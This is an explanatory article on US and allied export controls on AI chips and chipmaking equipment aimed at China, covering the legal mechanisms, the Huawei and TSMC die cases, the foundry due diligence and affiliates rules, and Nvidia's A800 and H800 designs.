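# Export controls on advanced computing aimed at China, and the channels around them

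## How export controls on computing work

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Processors are dual-use because the same chip can train a chatbot or simulate a warhead. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit the computing capacity that China can buy or build, and the Netherlands, Japan and other allies have added restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the American rules, which make up the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The long-term trend is towards more control, though *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert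 from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the expansion as coming "in fits and starts".

### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Its designers start from an instruction set architecture, which specifies the commands that software can give the processor. Design teams for general-purpose processors usually license an existing architecture from the American company Intel or the British company Arm, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Designers of AI chips, such as the American companies Nvidia and AMD, typically use their own. They then draw and check the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the EDA market together with Siemens EDA, the US-based unit of a German group.

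Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The hardest machine to replace inside a foundry is the lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern onto silicon with ultraviolet light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It has two Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A foundry also needs hundreds of machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. These come mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Practically every advanced foundry depends on some American machines, which gives US law much of its reach.

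The finished processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and Micron in the United States makes the rest. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory on one base. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the chips into servers, some for American brands like Dell and Super Micro. The servers go into data centres, and customers anywhere can rent their computing capacity over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest fleets of data centres. The end product is an AI model, a file of trained parameters. American companies train the strongest models, and Chinese companies are their nearest rivals.

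Computing gets harder to contain at each step from chipmaking machines to servers, rented computing and published models. An EUV lithography machine weighs well over a hundred tonnes and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running, while a server fits in a crate. Customers can rent computing from another country without moving the chip, and anyone can copy a published model.

### What counts as an export

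BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes between exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Shipping a server from Texas to a buyer in Malaysia is an export. If the buyer sends it on to Shenzhen, that is a re-export. If the buyer instead gives it to another company in Kuala Lumpur, or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, even though the server hasn't crossed a border. The law treats a shipment routed through a third country as an export to its final destination. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed" export to that person's country.

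An item that is "subject to the EAR" is under BIS's jurisdiction, but it may still be exported without a licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the licence requirement depends on four facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A control can be based on any of these.

Controls usually depend on both the item and its destination. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a code and a technical description. For AI chips, the description is based largely on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing power. An exporter looks up the code, then checks it against a chart of countries. China is in Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. Hong Kong counts as China for this purpose, and the rules name Macau separately.

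BIS controls exports to *named users* through the Entity List. Exporting to an organisation on the list requires a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The type of item hardly matters, and BIS tells exporters in its training material that even low-technology consumer goods may need a licence if the recipient is an end user of concern.

*End use* is the most flexible ground for control. It covers what the buyer intends to do with the item, wherever the buyer is. It generally depends on the seller's "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty.

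Each type of control has a weakness. Destination controls are simple to apply but burden harmless buyers in the same country. A listed company can buy through an affiliate under another name. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. End-use controls can reach anyone, but they work only as well as sellers can find out what their customers are doing.

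Regulators therefore combine them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there, that is, of chips going on to users or uses that the law does not allow. The same rule requires a licence for such chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. (Since that month US rules write "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones wrote AI.)

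### Licences and how BIS decides on them

A licence requirement allows exports that BIS approves, and the review policy attached to it determines how close it comes to a ban. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts.

In January 2026, BIS kept the licence requirement for Nvidia's H200 chip but replaced the presumption of denial for exports to buyers in China with case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions (Federal Register, 2026). It expected about a hundred more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed. The change covered only exports from the United States. Re-exports of the same chip to China from a third country still faced a presumption of denial.

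Some shipments that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. BIS often uses exceptions to spare allies the licence requirement.

### Goods made outside the United States

A TSMC chip may never touch American soil. Two doctrines bring some foreign-made goods under the EAR all the same.

The de minimis rule is the older and less strict of the two. It leaves a foreign-made product outside the EAR if the controlled American parts and bundled software in it make up 25 percent or less of its total value. For the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 percent. Suppose a Japanese company sells a $10 million machine to a Chinese factory. This rule would give BIS jurisdiction if the machine contained $3 million of controlled American components (30 percent), but not if it contained $2 million (20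 percent).

For several kinds of chipmaking equipment bound for China, BIS has cut the ceiling to zero, so a single controlled American integrated circuit inside a machine can be enough to bring it under American export rules. For one class of lithography machine, the zero ceiling does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. According to a footnote in the regulations, Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

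The foreign direct product rule needs no American parts at all. It looks at how a product came to be made. There are two main routes into it:

1. The product is the direct result of specified American technology or software, for instance a chip designed with American EDA programs.
2. A plant made the product, and the plant, or a major component of it, is itself the direct result of American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.

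The foreign direct product rule is a family of rules. The regulations contained eleven in April 2026, each pairing a set of products with a set of destinations, users or uses. In 2020, BIS applied one to a single company, Huawei. The rule for advanced computing covers listed AI chips headed anywhere in the world, and Morrison Foerster notes that the rule of November 2026 kept that worldwide scope. For example, if a designer in Singapore sells a buyer in Frankfurt an AI chip that exceeds the limits and was made in Taiwan on a production line with American etching machines, the sale is subject to the EAR. The four questions above then determine whether it needs a licence. The rule for chipmaking equipment also takes account of a machine's components, so it can cover a foreign machine merely because the machine contains a chip from a plant that uses American equipment.

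BIS could claim jurisdiction over almost any advanced chip in the world, but in practice it relies on foreign companies to comply. They mostly have reason to do so as long as they need American tools and software. BIS officials can carry out checks abroad, but under the regulations they must act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible.

### Published information

The EAR do not cover published technology and software, with a few exceptions such as certain encryption software and files for making firearms. "Published" means available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting on an open website is enough. The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, and some material released to develop a public technical standard.

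Information that is lawfully made public is generally not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), regardless of its military value. A company may need a licence to send a chip design to Shenzhen if it keeps the design as a trade secret, but generally not if it has lawfully posted the design online for anyone to see. Fundamental research is also excluded, but results that a laboratory decides to keep proprietary can become subject to the regulations again.

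### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Governments have restricted exports of computing power before. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in which any member could block another's sale of a listed item. The list included computers above a set processing speed, but ordinary machines kept overtaking the limit. By the 1990s, the limit was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). American officials set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS in 1991 and raised it to 1,500 in 1994. After CoCom ended, the United States set new limits for sales to China. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian ones. By early 2002, the limit was 190,000 MTOPS.

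Faster processors and clustering both undermined export limits on individual computers. In 1994, NASA engineers linked sixteen ordinary personal computers into a working parallel machine. After that, a limit on each computer did little to restrict what a determined buyer could assemble. In April 2026, the EAR still contained a later version of those limits, in a clause about foreign-made computers sent to "Computer Tier 3 destinations".

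The current controls reverse the 1990s policy of repeatedly loosening thresholds. According to CSET, BIS does not intend ever to loosen its threshold for AI chips, so even the processors in phones and laptops will probably cross it in time. The controls would then cover more and more everyday goods. BIS can still relax the controls without changing the threshold, as it did when it softened its review of H200 licences.

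CoCom lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Western governments wanted to ease Russia's access to high technology, and according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993. They agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995. It keeps common lists of arms and dual-use goods, and 42 states take part. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia among the members. It does not list China or Taiwan, which has the most advanced foundries.

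Under the founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member state alone decides whether to allow or refuse a transfer, so no member can veto another's sale. Changes to the common lists need consensus. Governments that apply a list under their own law and at their own discretion are unlikely to let others change it over their objection. But consensus also gives each member a veto over what goes on the list, and Russia has had strong reason to use its veto since it invaded Ukraine. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted those controls themselves. The changes that the chair highlighted for 2025 covered items such as lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites.

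Work on chip controls has moved elsewhere. In September 2024 BIS announced controls on quantum computing and chipmaking equipment. Its partners had reached "broad technical agreement" on them, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024). The controls impose a worldwide licence requirement, with an exception for countries that have adopted matching controls, as Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) explains. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* treats this as an early step towards a new regime, possibly one without Russia, but warns that members of a real regime would first need to agree on strategy. In September 2026 the European Commission added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the EU's common list, according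 to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Gaps evidently remain, since Chen and Tozzi, in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2026), were still urging Washington in July to rally its partners.

### What officials say the controls are for

In October 2022 BIS justified the first broad controls by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses, including surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had stated a broader aim, saying that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in the technologies that underlie computing.

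Both aims have survived a change of administration. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register cites maintaining American technological superiority, and one condition caps shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold to customers in the United States. This cap limits China's computing capacity relative to that of the United States, regardless of who uses the chips. The November 2026 rule again focuses on how computing is used, citing weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, on the ground that they pose less of a threat.

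The two aims call for different measures of success. A sale to a Chinese online retailer does not undermine the aim of keeping chips from the Chinese army as long as the chips stay with the retailer, but every chip sold to China matters if the aim is to preserve the US lead over China. BIS connects the two aims by arguing that anyone with enough computing power can train models able to support military and intelligence work. That is plausible for a general-purpose technology, but it makes the military aim very hard to distinguish from the competitive one.

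### Evasion, lawful avoidance and uncontrolled channels

Press reports and officials often use "circumvention" for any way in which restricted computing reaches China. It covers three legally different things.

Evasion means breaking a rule. For example, a trader in Malaysia who buys AI servers, declares that they are for a local data centre and then ships them to Shenzhen without a licence has illegally re-exported them.

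Lawful avoidance means arranging business so that a rule does not apply. After the October 2022 limits, Nvidia legally sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections to other chips, which kept it below the export-control threshold.

An uncontrolled channel is one that no rule covers. One example is RISC-V, an instruction set architecture that a Swiss body manages and anyone may use free of charge. A Chinese company that designs a processor around it has no restriction to break or avoid, and CSET concludes that BIS cannot restrict the publication of the standard.

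A government needs inspectors and prosecutors to stop evasion. It can stop lawful avoidance only by rewriting the rule, and it may have no legal power to write a rule for an uncontrolled channel. The boundaries between these categories also change, and people dispute where they were in the past. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to keep companies from circumventing existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. But the rule's text calls the requirement "new" and an extension of existing controls, which suggests that at least some of this renting had been lawful. The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions contestable.

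## Supercomputing centres and Huawei: controls on named institutions

In February 2015 BIS added four Chinese institutions to the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had built Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou that had led the Top500 ranking since June 2013. Tianhe-2 ran on 32,000 Xeon processors and 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators, all made by Intel. BIS said it believed that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were used in "nuclear explosive activities".

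In August 2014 the Commerce Department had already told Intel that it needed a licence to supply chips for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Intel applied and the department refused. The refusal became public in April 2015. The university had planned to use newer Intel accelerators to raise Tianhe-2's peak speed from 55 petaflops to about 100 (one petaflops is a thousand trillion operations per second).

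### Sunway TaihuLight and the case for substitution

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, replaced Tianhe-2 at the top of the Top500 list and held first place for two years. It reached 93 petaflops on the Top500 test, nearly three times Tianhe-2's score, with 40,960 processors that Chinese engineers had designed. Critics of export controls often simplify this to say that Washington refused the chips and China then made better ones.

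The refusal to let Intel supply the chips can't have started the Sunway programme, which was already years old. A machine in Jinan had used an earlier, 16-core Sunway chip in 2011. The fourteen months between the news about Intel and the June 2016 list were also too short to design a new processor, manufacture 40,960 of them and install them. The refusal may well have made it easier to get money for the next generation. The 2015 listing didn't cover the people who built TaihuLight. BIS didn't list the Wuxi centre or the Shanghai institute that designed the processor until April 2021.

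TaihuLight showed that China could design a processor fast enough to top the Top500 ranking, but it was weaker evidence that China could replace Intel's chips. The Top500 test solves a large, dense system of linear equations, which rewards raw arithmetic speed. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on moving data in and out of memory, TaihuLight managed 0.37 petaflops in 2016, against 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2. Programmers also had to rewrite their software for the new chip, and the machine's network still relied on chips from Mellanox, an Israeli company.

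Tianhe-2 is the better test because it shows how a refused customer responded. The university designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace the Xeon Phi, but kept the old Intel Xeons as the main processors. The upgraded machine entered the Top500 in June 2018 at 61 petaflops, with a peak of about 100. The refusal had delayed the upgrade by roughly three years, even though the customer was well funded. A supercomputing centre can also accept substitute hardware more easily than most customers, because it buys one machine at a time, the state pays, and its own staff can adapt the programs.

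The university also kept buying abroad, using other names that BIS added to the university's entry in June 2019. Any control on named users can be evaded this way, and the problem became much larger with Huawei.

### Huawei, from the listing to the Mate 60

Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and phones, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips. BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. The agency's stated reason was that American prosecutors had charged Huawei with violating sanctions on Iran, a matter unrelated to computing power.

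At first the listing did not cover most of the chips that TSMC made for HiSilicon in Taiwan, because it restricted only items subject to the EAR and those chips contained too little controlled American content. BIS also issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep supporting existing Huawei networks and phones, and renewed it until August 2020.

BIS closed the TSMC gap by extending the foreign direct product rule twice. In May 2020 it extended the rule to chips that Huawei or HiSilicon had designed, if a foundry made them with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to foreign-made chips of any design when Huawei was a party to the transaction as buyer, intermediary or end user. TSMC stopped deliveries when the grace period ended. The company said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September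 2020, in a statement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*.

The loss of TSMC hurt Huawei, which sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020 and whose revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. But BIS still approved 113 licences for sales to Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021, worth $61 billion, according to figures released in Congress. (A licence's value is a ceiling on sales and a poor guide to what the supplier shipped.) Among other things, Huawei could keep buying phone processors from the American company Qualcomm, as long as they did not support 5G.

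In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new HiSilicon processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made the processor on a 7-nanometre process. SMIC had itself been on the Entity List since December 2020, and it worked without EUV machines, which Dutch export policy had kept out of China. The phone showed that Huawei could get a competitive phone chip at home three years after the cut-off. SMIC's process was still less advanced than the 5-nanometre process TSMC had used for Huawei's 2020 flagship chip.

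A phone chip is also much easier to make than an AI chip. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* puts the Kirin 9000S at about 107 square millimetres and Huawei's AI processor, the Ascend 910B, at 665. A single defect can ruin a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuit), so large dies fail more often. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 81 percent of the phone dies would work but only 26 percent of the Ascend dies. Designers do better by building in spare circuits, but the difference helps explain why Huawei still had good reason to want dies from TSMC.

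### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei obtained TSMC-made chips in very large numbers. In October 2024 TechInsights opened Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered chips matching the one in the processor, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. It said that it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei, and it sent TSMC a report to clear itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. BIS nonetheless put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

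US government officials told CSIS, the Washington think tank, that TSMC had manufactured more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and 3DTested reports that the analyst Lennart Heim also arrived at about 3 million. The official figure is a minimum, so these estimates don't strictly conflict, but a gap of 900,000 dies would be enough for another 450,000 of Huawei's later Ascend 910C processors, which each combine two such dies.

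CSIS and SemiAnalysis both describe the supply as a violation of export controls. That is hard to dispute if the dies were for Huawei, because the August 2020 rule covers any such sale in which Huawei is a party. It is less clear who knew where the dies were going. Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders, so checking its name would not have alerted TSMC, and a Chinese company could legally have TSMC make chips that stayed below the performance limits. While the scheme ran, Huawei's listing did little more than stop TSMC from selling to Huawei under Huawei's own name.

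SemiAnalysis calls the result a "Die Bank". While SMIC was struggling to get Ascend production going, the stock from TSMC allowed Huawei to ship AI processors in volume.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had foreseen that customers might lie to foundries. In October 2023 it issued guidance telling foundries to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS explained why this had not been enough in the preamble to a new rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance limits. A customer can also order a die just below the threshold and then pay another company to package it into something more powerful. Some contracts bar the foundry from looking inside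 the design file, and even an engineer who has the file can struggle to work out how fast the chip will be.

The Ascend die may well have fallen below the threshold in this way. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on a 7-nanometre process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, a die of 665 square millimetres would have about 44 billion.

Under the rule, which foundries had to follow from 31 January 2025, BIS now presumes that a chip is restricted unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. BIS relies on two facts that are hard to fake, the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. The foundry knows the process because it runs it, and the foundry and the packaging company can together establish the transistor count.

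The presumption covers every logic chip (a chip that processes data, as opposed to memory) made on a "16/14 nanometer node" or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced processes use. BIS treats such a chip as belonging to 3A090.a, the code for the most powerful AI chips. That takes in the processor of any recent phone. The presumption binds the foundry and also the OSAT companies, the contractors that package and test chips for others. They can overcome it in three ways, which the law firm WSGR sets out:

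1. The US government trusts the designer. BIS began with a list of 33 *approved* designers, including Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek and Sony. A second group, *authorised* designers, need no individual approval at first. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS regards as low-risk, must have no parent company in China or another D:5 country, and must give the foundry information about themselves, which it reports to BIS every quarter.
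2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and the other D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package contains no HBM, the ceiling is higher in later years: 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
3. An approved OSAT company packages the chip and attests to the same facts. The first list had 24 companies on it, TSMC and Samsung among them.

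The transistor count covers everything in the finished package, so a customer cannot reduce it by splitting a large processor into several small dies and joining them there. An order like Sophgo's would probably have failed, because a Chinese company can be neither approved nor authorised, and a package containing the Ascend die would have exceeded 30 billion transistors on the estimate above. The foundry would then have needed a licence, regardless of who the customer claimed to be.

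The foundry must also fill in a vetting form for authorised designers. Its questions include whether the designer is a genuine business, whether anyone in the deal appears on a US government screening list, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder, and whether somebody seems to be paying too much. The foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" before it ships.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant the authorised status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers would have kept it only if they applied to join the approved list, and then only for 180 days after applying. Shortly before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to lead to about 75 more requests and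 20 more approved designers.

### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways out

Two of the three routes did not depend on who the designer was. A small company with an address in Singapore and owners in Shenzhen could order a chip with 25 billion transistors from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea, and the foundry could clear the order itself.

The rule of November 2026 ends this for designers in certain countries. The Korean reporter 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the second and third routes no longer apply if the designer, or the headquarters of its ultimate parent, is in China, Russia or another country of concern. They are also closed to designers in Singapore and the four other countries that the rule singles out for diversion risk. These designers can use only the first route, which requires the US government to accept the designer itself.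 이 says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up paper companies in South-East Asia that order AI chips in pieces small enough to pass. BIS says more generally that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced production in third countries.

A designer with a Chinese parent now seems to have no route left, since the 2025 rule already kept such companies off the approved list. A foundry would apparently need a licence to send it even a modest chip of a few billion transistors, if the chip was made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one. This restriction is much broader than one on AI chips, and it affects honest companies too. 이 notes that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the routes now closed, and reports concern about lost business at Samsung's foundry and at the five other South Korean companies on the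 packaging list.

The amendment also clarified what the presumption leads to. In January 2025, a chip with a restricted classification needed a licence for every country, because BIS had just issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the scheme, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. A presumed AI chip now needs a licence when it is going to a country or a use for which BIS still requires one.

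### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei's dies needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China could not yet make in quantity in 2024. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security brought HBM under control in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The control covers memory stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which every type of HBM then in production exceeded. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. If a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, whether the product needs a licence generally depends on the processor's performance.

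Suppliers had until 31 December to comply. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung supplied China directly with 11.4 million HBM stacks in all, 7 million of them in the last month before the deadline, according to Podcast Pipeline's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), a digest of the SemiAnalysis article. These numbers rest on SemiAnalysis's private data, so they deserve some caution. But CSIS independently found that Huawei had stored enough HBM for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025).

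An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so Samsung's 11.4 million stacks would be enough for about 1.4 million processors. The 2.9 million dies, at two per processor, would be enough for almost the same number. Not all of the memory went to Huawei, so the match is partly coincidence, but it suggests that neither stock would have run out long before the other. If CSIS and SemiAnalysis are right, Huawei got the dies by evading export controls, whereas buying HBM before the control took effect was legal. BIS had given notice and a month's grace, and buyers used that month to buy HBM.

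SemiAnalysis expected the stock of dies to last only through 2025. After that, Huawei would depend on what Chinese factories could make, and the HBM control would matter more.

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

Huawei's listing eventually named about 150 affiliates. BIS had to name each one because restrictions generally apply only to the companies on the list, a rule that JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* calls the "legally distinct" standard. A listed company could quickly set up a new subsidiary, and an exporter could sell to it until BIS noticed and listed it, provided that the goods did not go on to the parent.

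On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced this standard with a rule based on ownership. According to the bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule automatically restricts any entity that is at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip designer and another owns 20 percent, exporters must treat the designer as if it were listed. A listed company's majority-owned subsidiary can also bring its own subsidiaries under the rule. If the listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. The rule applies in the same way to the Military End-User List, a separate list of companies tied to foreign armed forces.

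BIS took the idea from the US Treasury, whose financial sanctions have long worked this way. The exporter has to find out who owns its customer. Under a new warning sign described in JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, an exporter that knows of a listed owner but cannot determine the size of the stake must apply to BIS for a licence. A stake of 49 percent does not automatically trigger the rule, so owners could lawfully restructure their holdings to avoid automatic coverage.

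The rule would have been of doubtful use against a front company like the one in the TSMC case. It catches subsidiaries, and no public record shows that Huawei owned any part of Sophgo. Its reach over ordinary business was very wide, however. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, fell under it at once because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. The Dutch government intervened in the company's management the next day, China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of parts. (The Dutch government had governance concerns of its own, so the American rule was not the only cause.)

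China responded on 9 October 2025 by announcing new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. The controls closely followed the American model. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The controls also included a 50 percent ownership rule for companies on China's own lists. The Chinese commerce ministry cited the affiliates rule as a provocation. American officials replied that China must have prepared such detailed controls long before. That is plausible, but the affiliates rule may still have provoked China to announce them.

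After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, the White House announced that it would suspend the affiliates rule for a year. In exchange, China suspended its October controls for the same period (National Law Review, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks. BIS had presented it as a national security measure, but the government suspended it to secure a supply of minerals, so companies on both sides could conclude that such rules are negotiable.

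DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported BIS's extension of the 50 percent rule's suspension to 10 January 2027 as a reprieve for the truce. In December 2026 the "legally distinct" standard therefore still applies, and exporters may deal with an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company if no other control prevents it. Without a further extension, the 50 percent rule will return in January. On 9 November 2026 China extended one of its own suspensions by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The suspended measure, which dates from April 2025, bans exports of dual-use goods to 16 American organisations. During the suspension, Chinese exporters can sell to them but must still apply for a licence.

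## The performance limits of 2022 and 2023, and the chips designed to fit under them

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control AI chips by their performance, whoever in China was buying, so the controls still applied if a listed company bought under another name. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List and set a presumption of denial for shipments to China. Six weeks earlier BIS had told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China its two strongest chips, the A100 and the H100, and the new entry turned that instruction into a general limit.

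### The two tests of October 2022

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two conditions. First, its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. For example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second would reach that threshold. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with chips other than working memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all its connections in both directions.

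BIS took the figures from manufacturers' brochures. It counted only the speed for dense matrices, not the doubled figures that Nvidia advertises for matrices with many zeros. The processing test also covered analogue and optical chips, so that an unusual design would not by itself exempt a chip.

The interconnect test made some sense. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread the training over hundreds or thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step. Slow connections leave the processors idle. A gaming card has a fast processor but no fast link to other chips, so the interconnect test kept it outside the controls.

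BIS seems to have based both thresholds on the A100, which was then two years old. The chip performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying those two numbers gives 4,992, just over the first threshold. Its NVLink connections (Nvidia's direct links between chips) carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second threshold.

### The A800 and H800

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia kept the processing performance and cut the interconnect bandwidth. The A800, which appeared in November 2022, was an A100 with 8 of its 12 NVLink connections, which gave it 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed in early 2023, was an H100 with NVLink reduced from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The ordinary PCIe connection to the rest of the server adds 64 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 128 for the H800, which keeps both chips below the limit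 of 600. Although 3A090 did not require it, Nvidia also removed most of the H800's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for physical simulation but hardly matters for AI.

Chinese designers also kept their chips under the limits, because the foreign direct product rule applied those limits to chips that TSMC made for them. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2022 that Biren, a Shanghai company, had lowered the published transfer rate of its BR100 from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second.

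Avoiding the limits this way was lawful, and Nvidia could sell both chips without a licence to any Chinese customer that was not itself restricted. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. That November, Tencent's president told investors that the company had enough H800s for at least a couple more generations of its main model.

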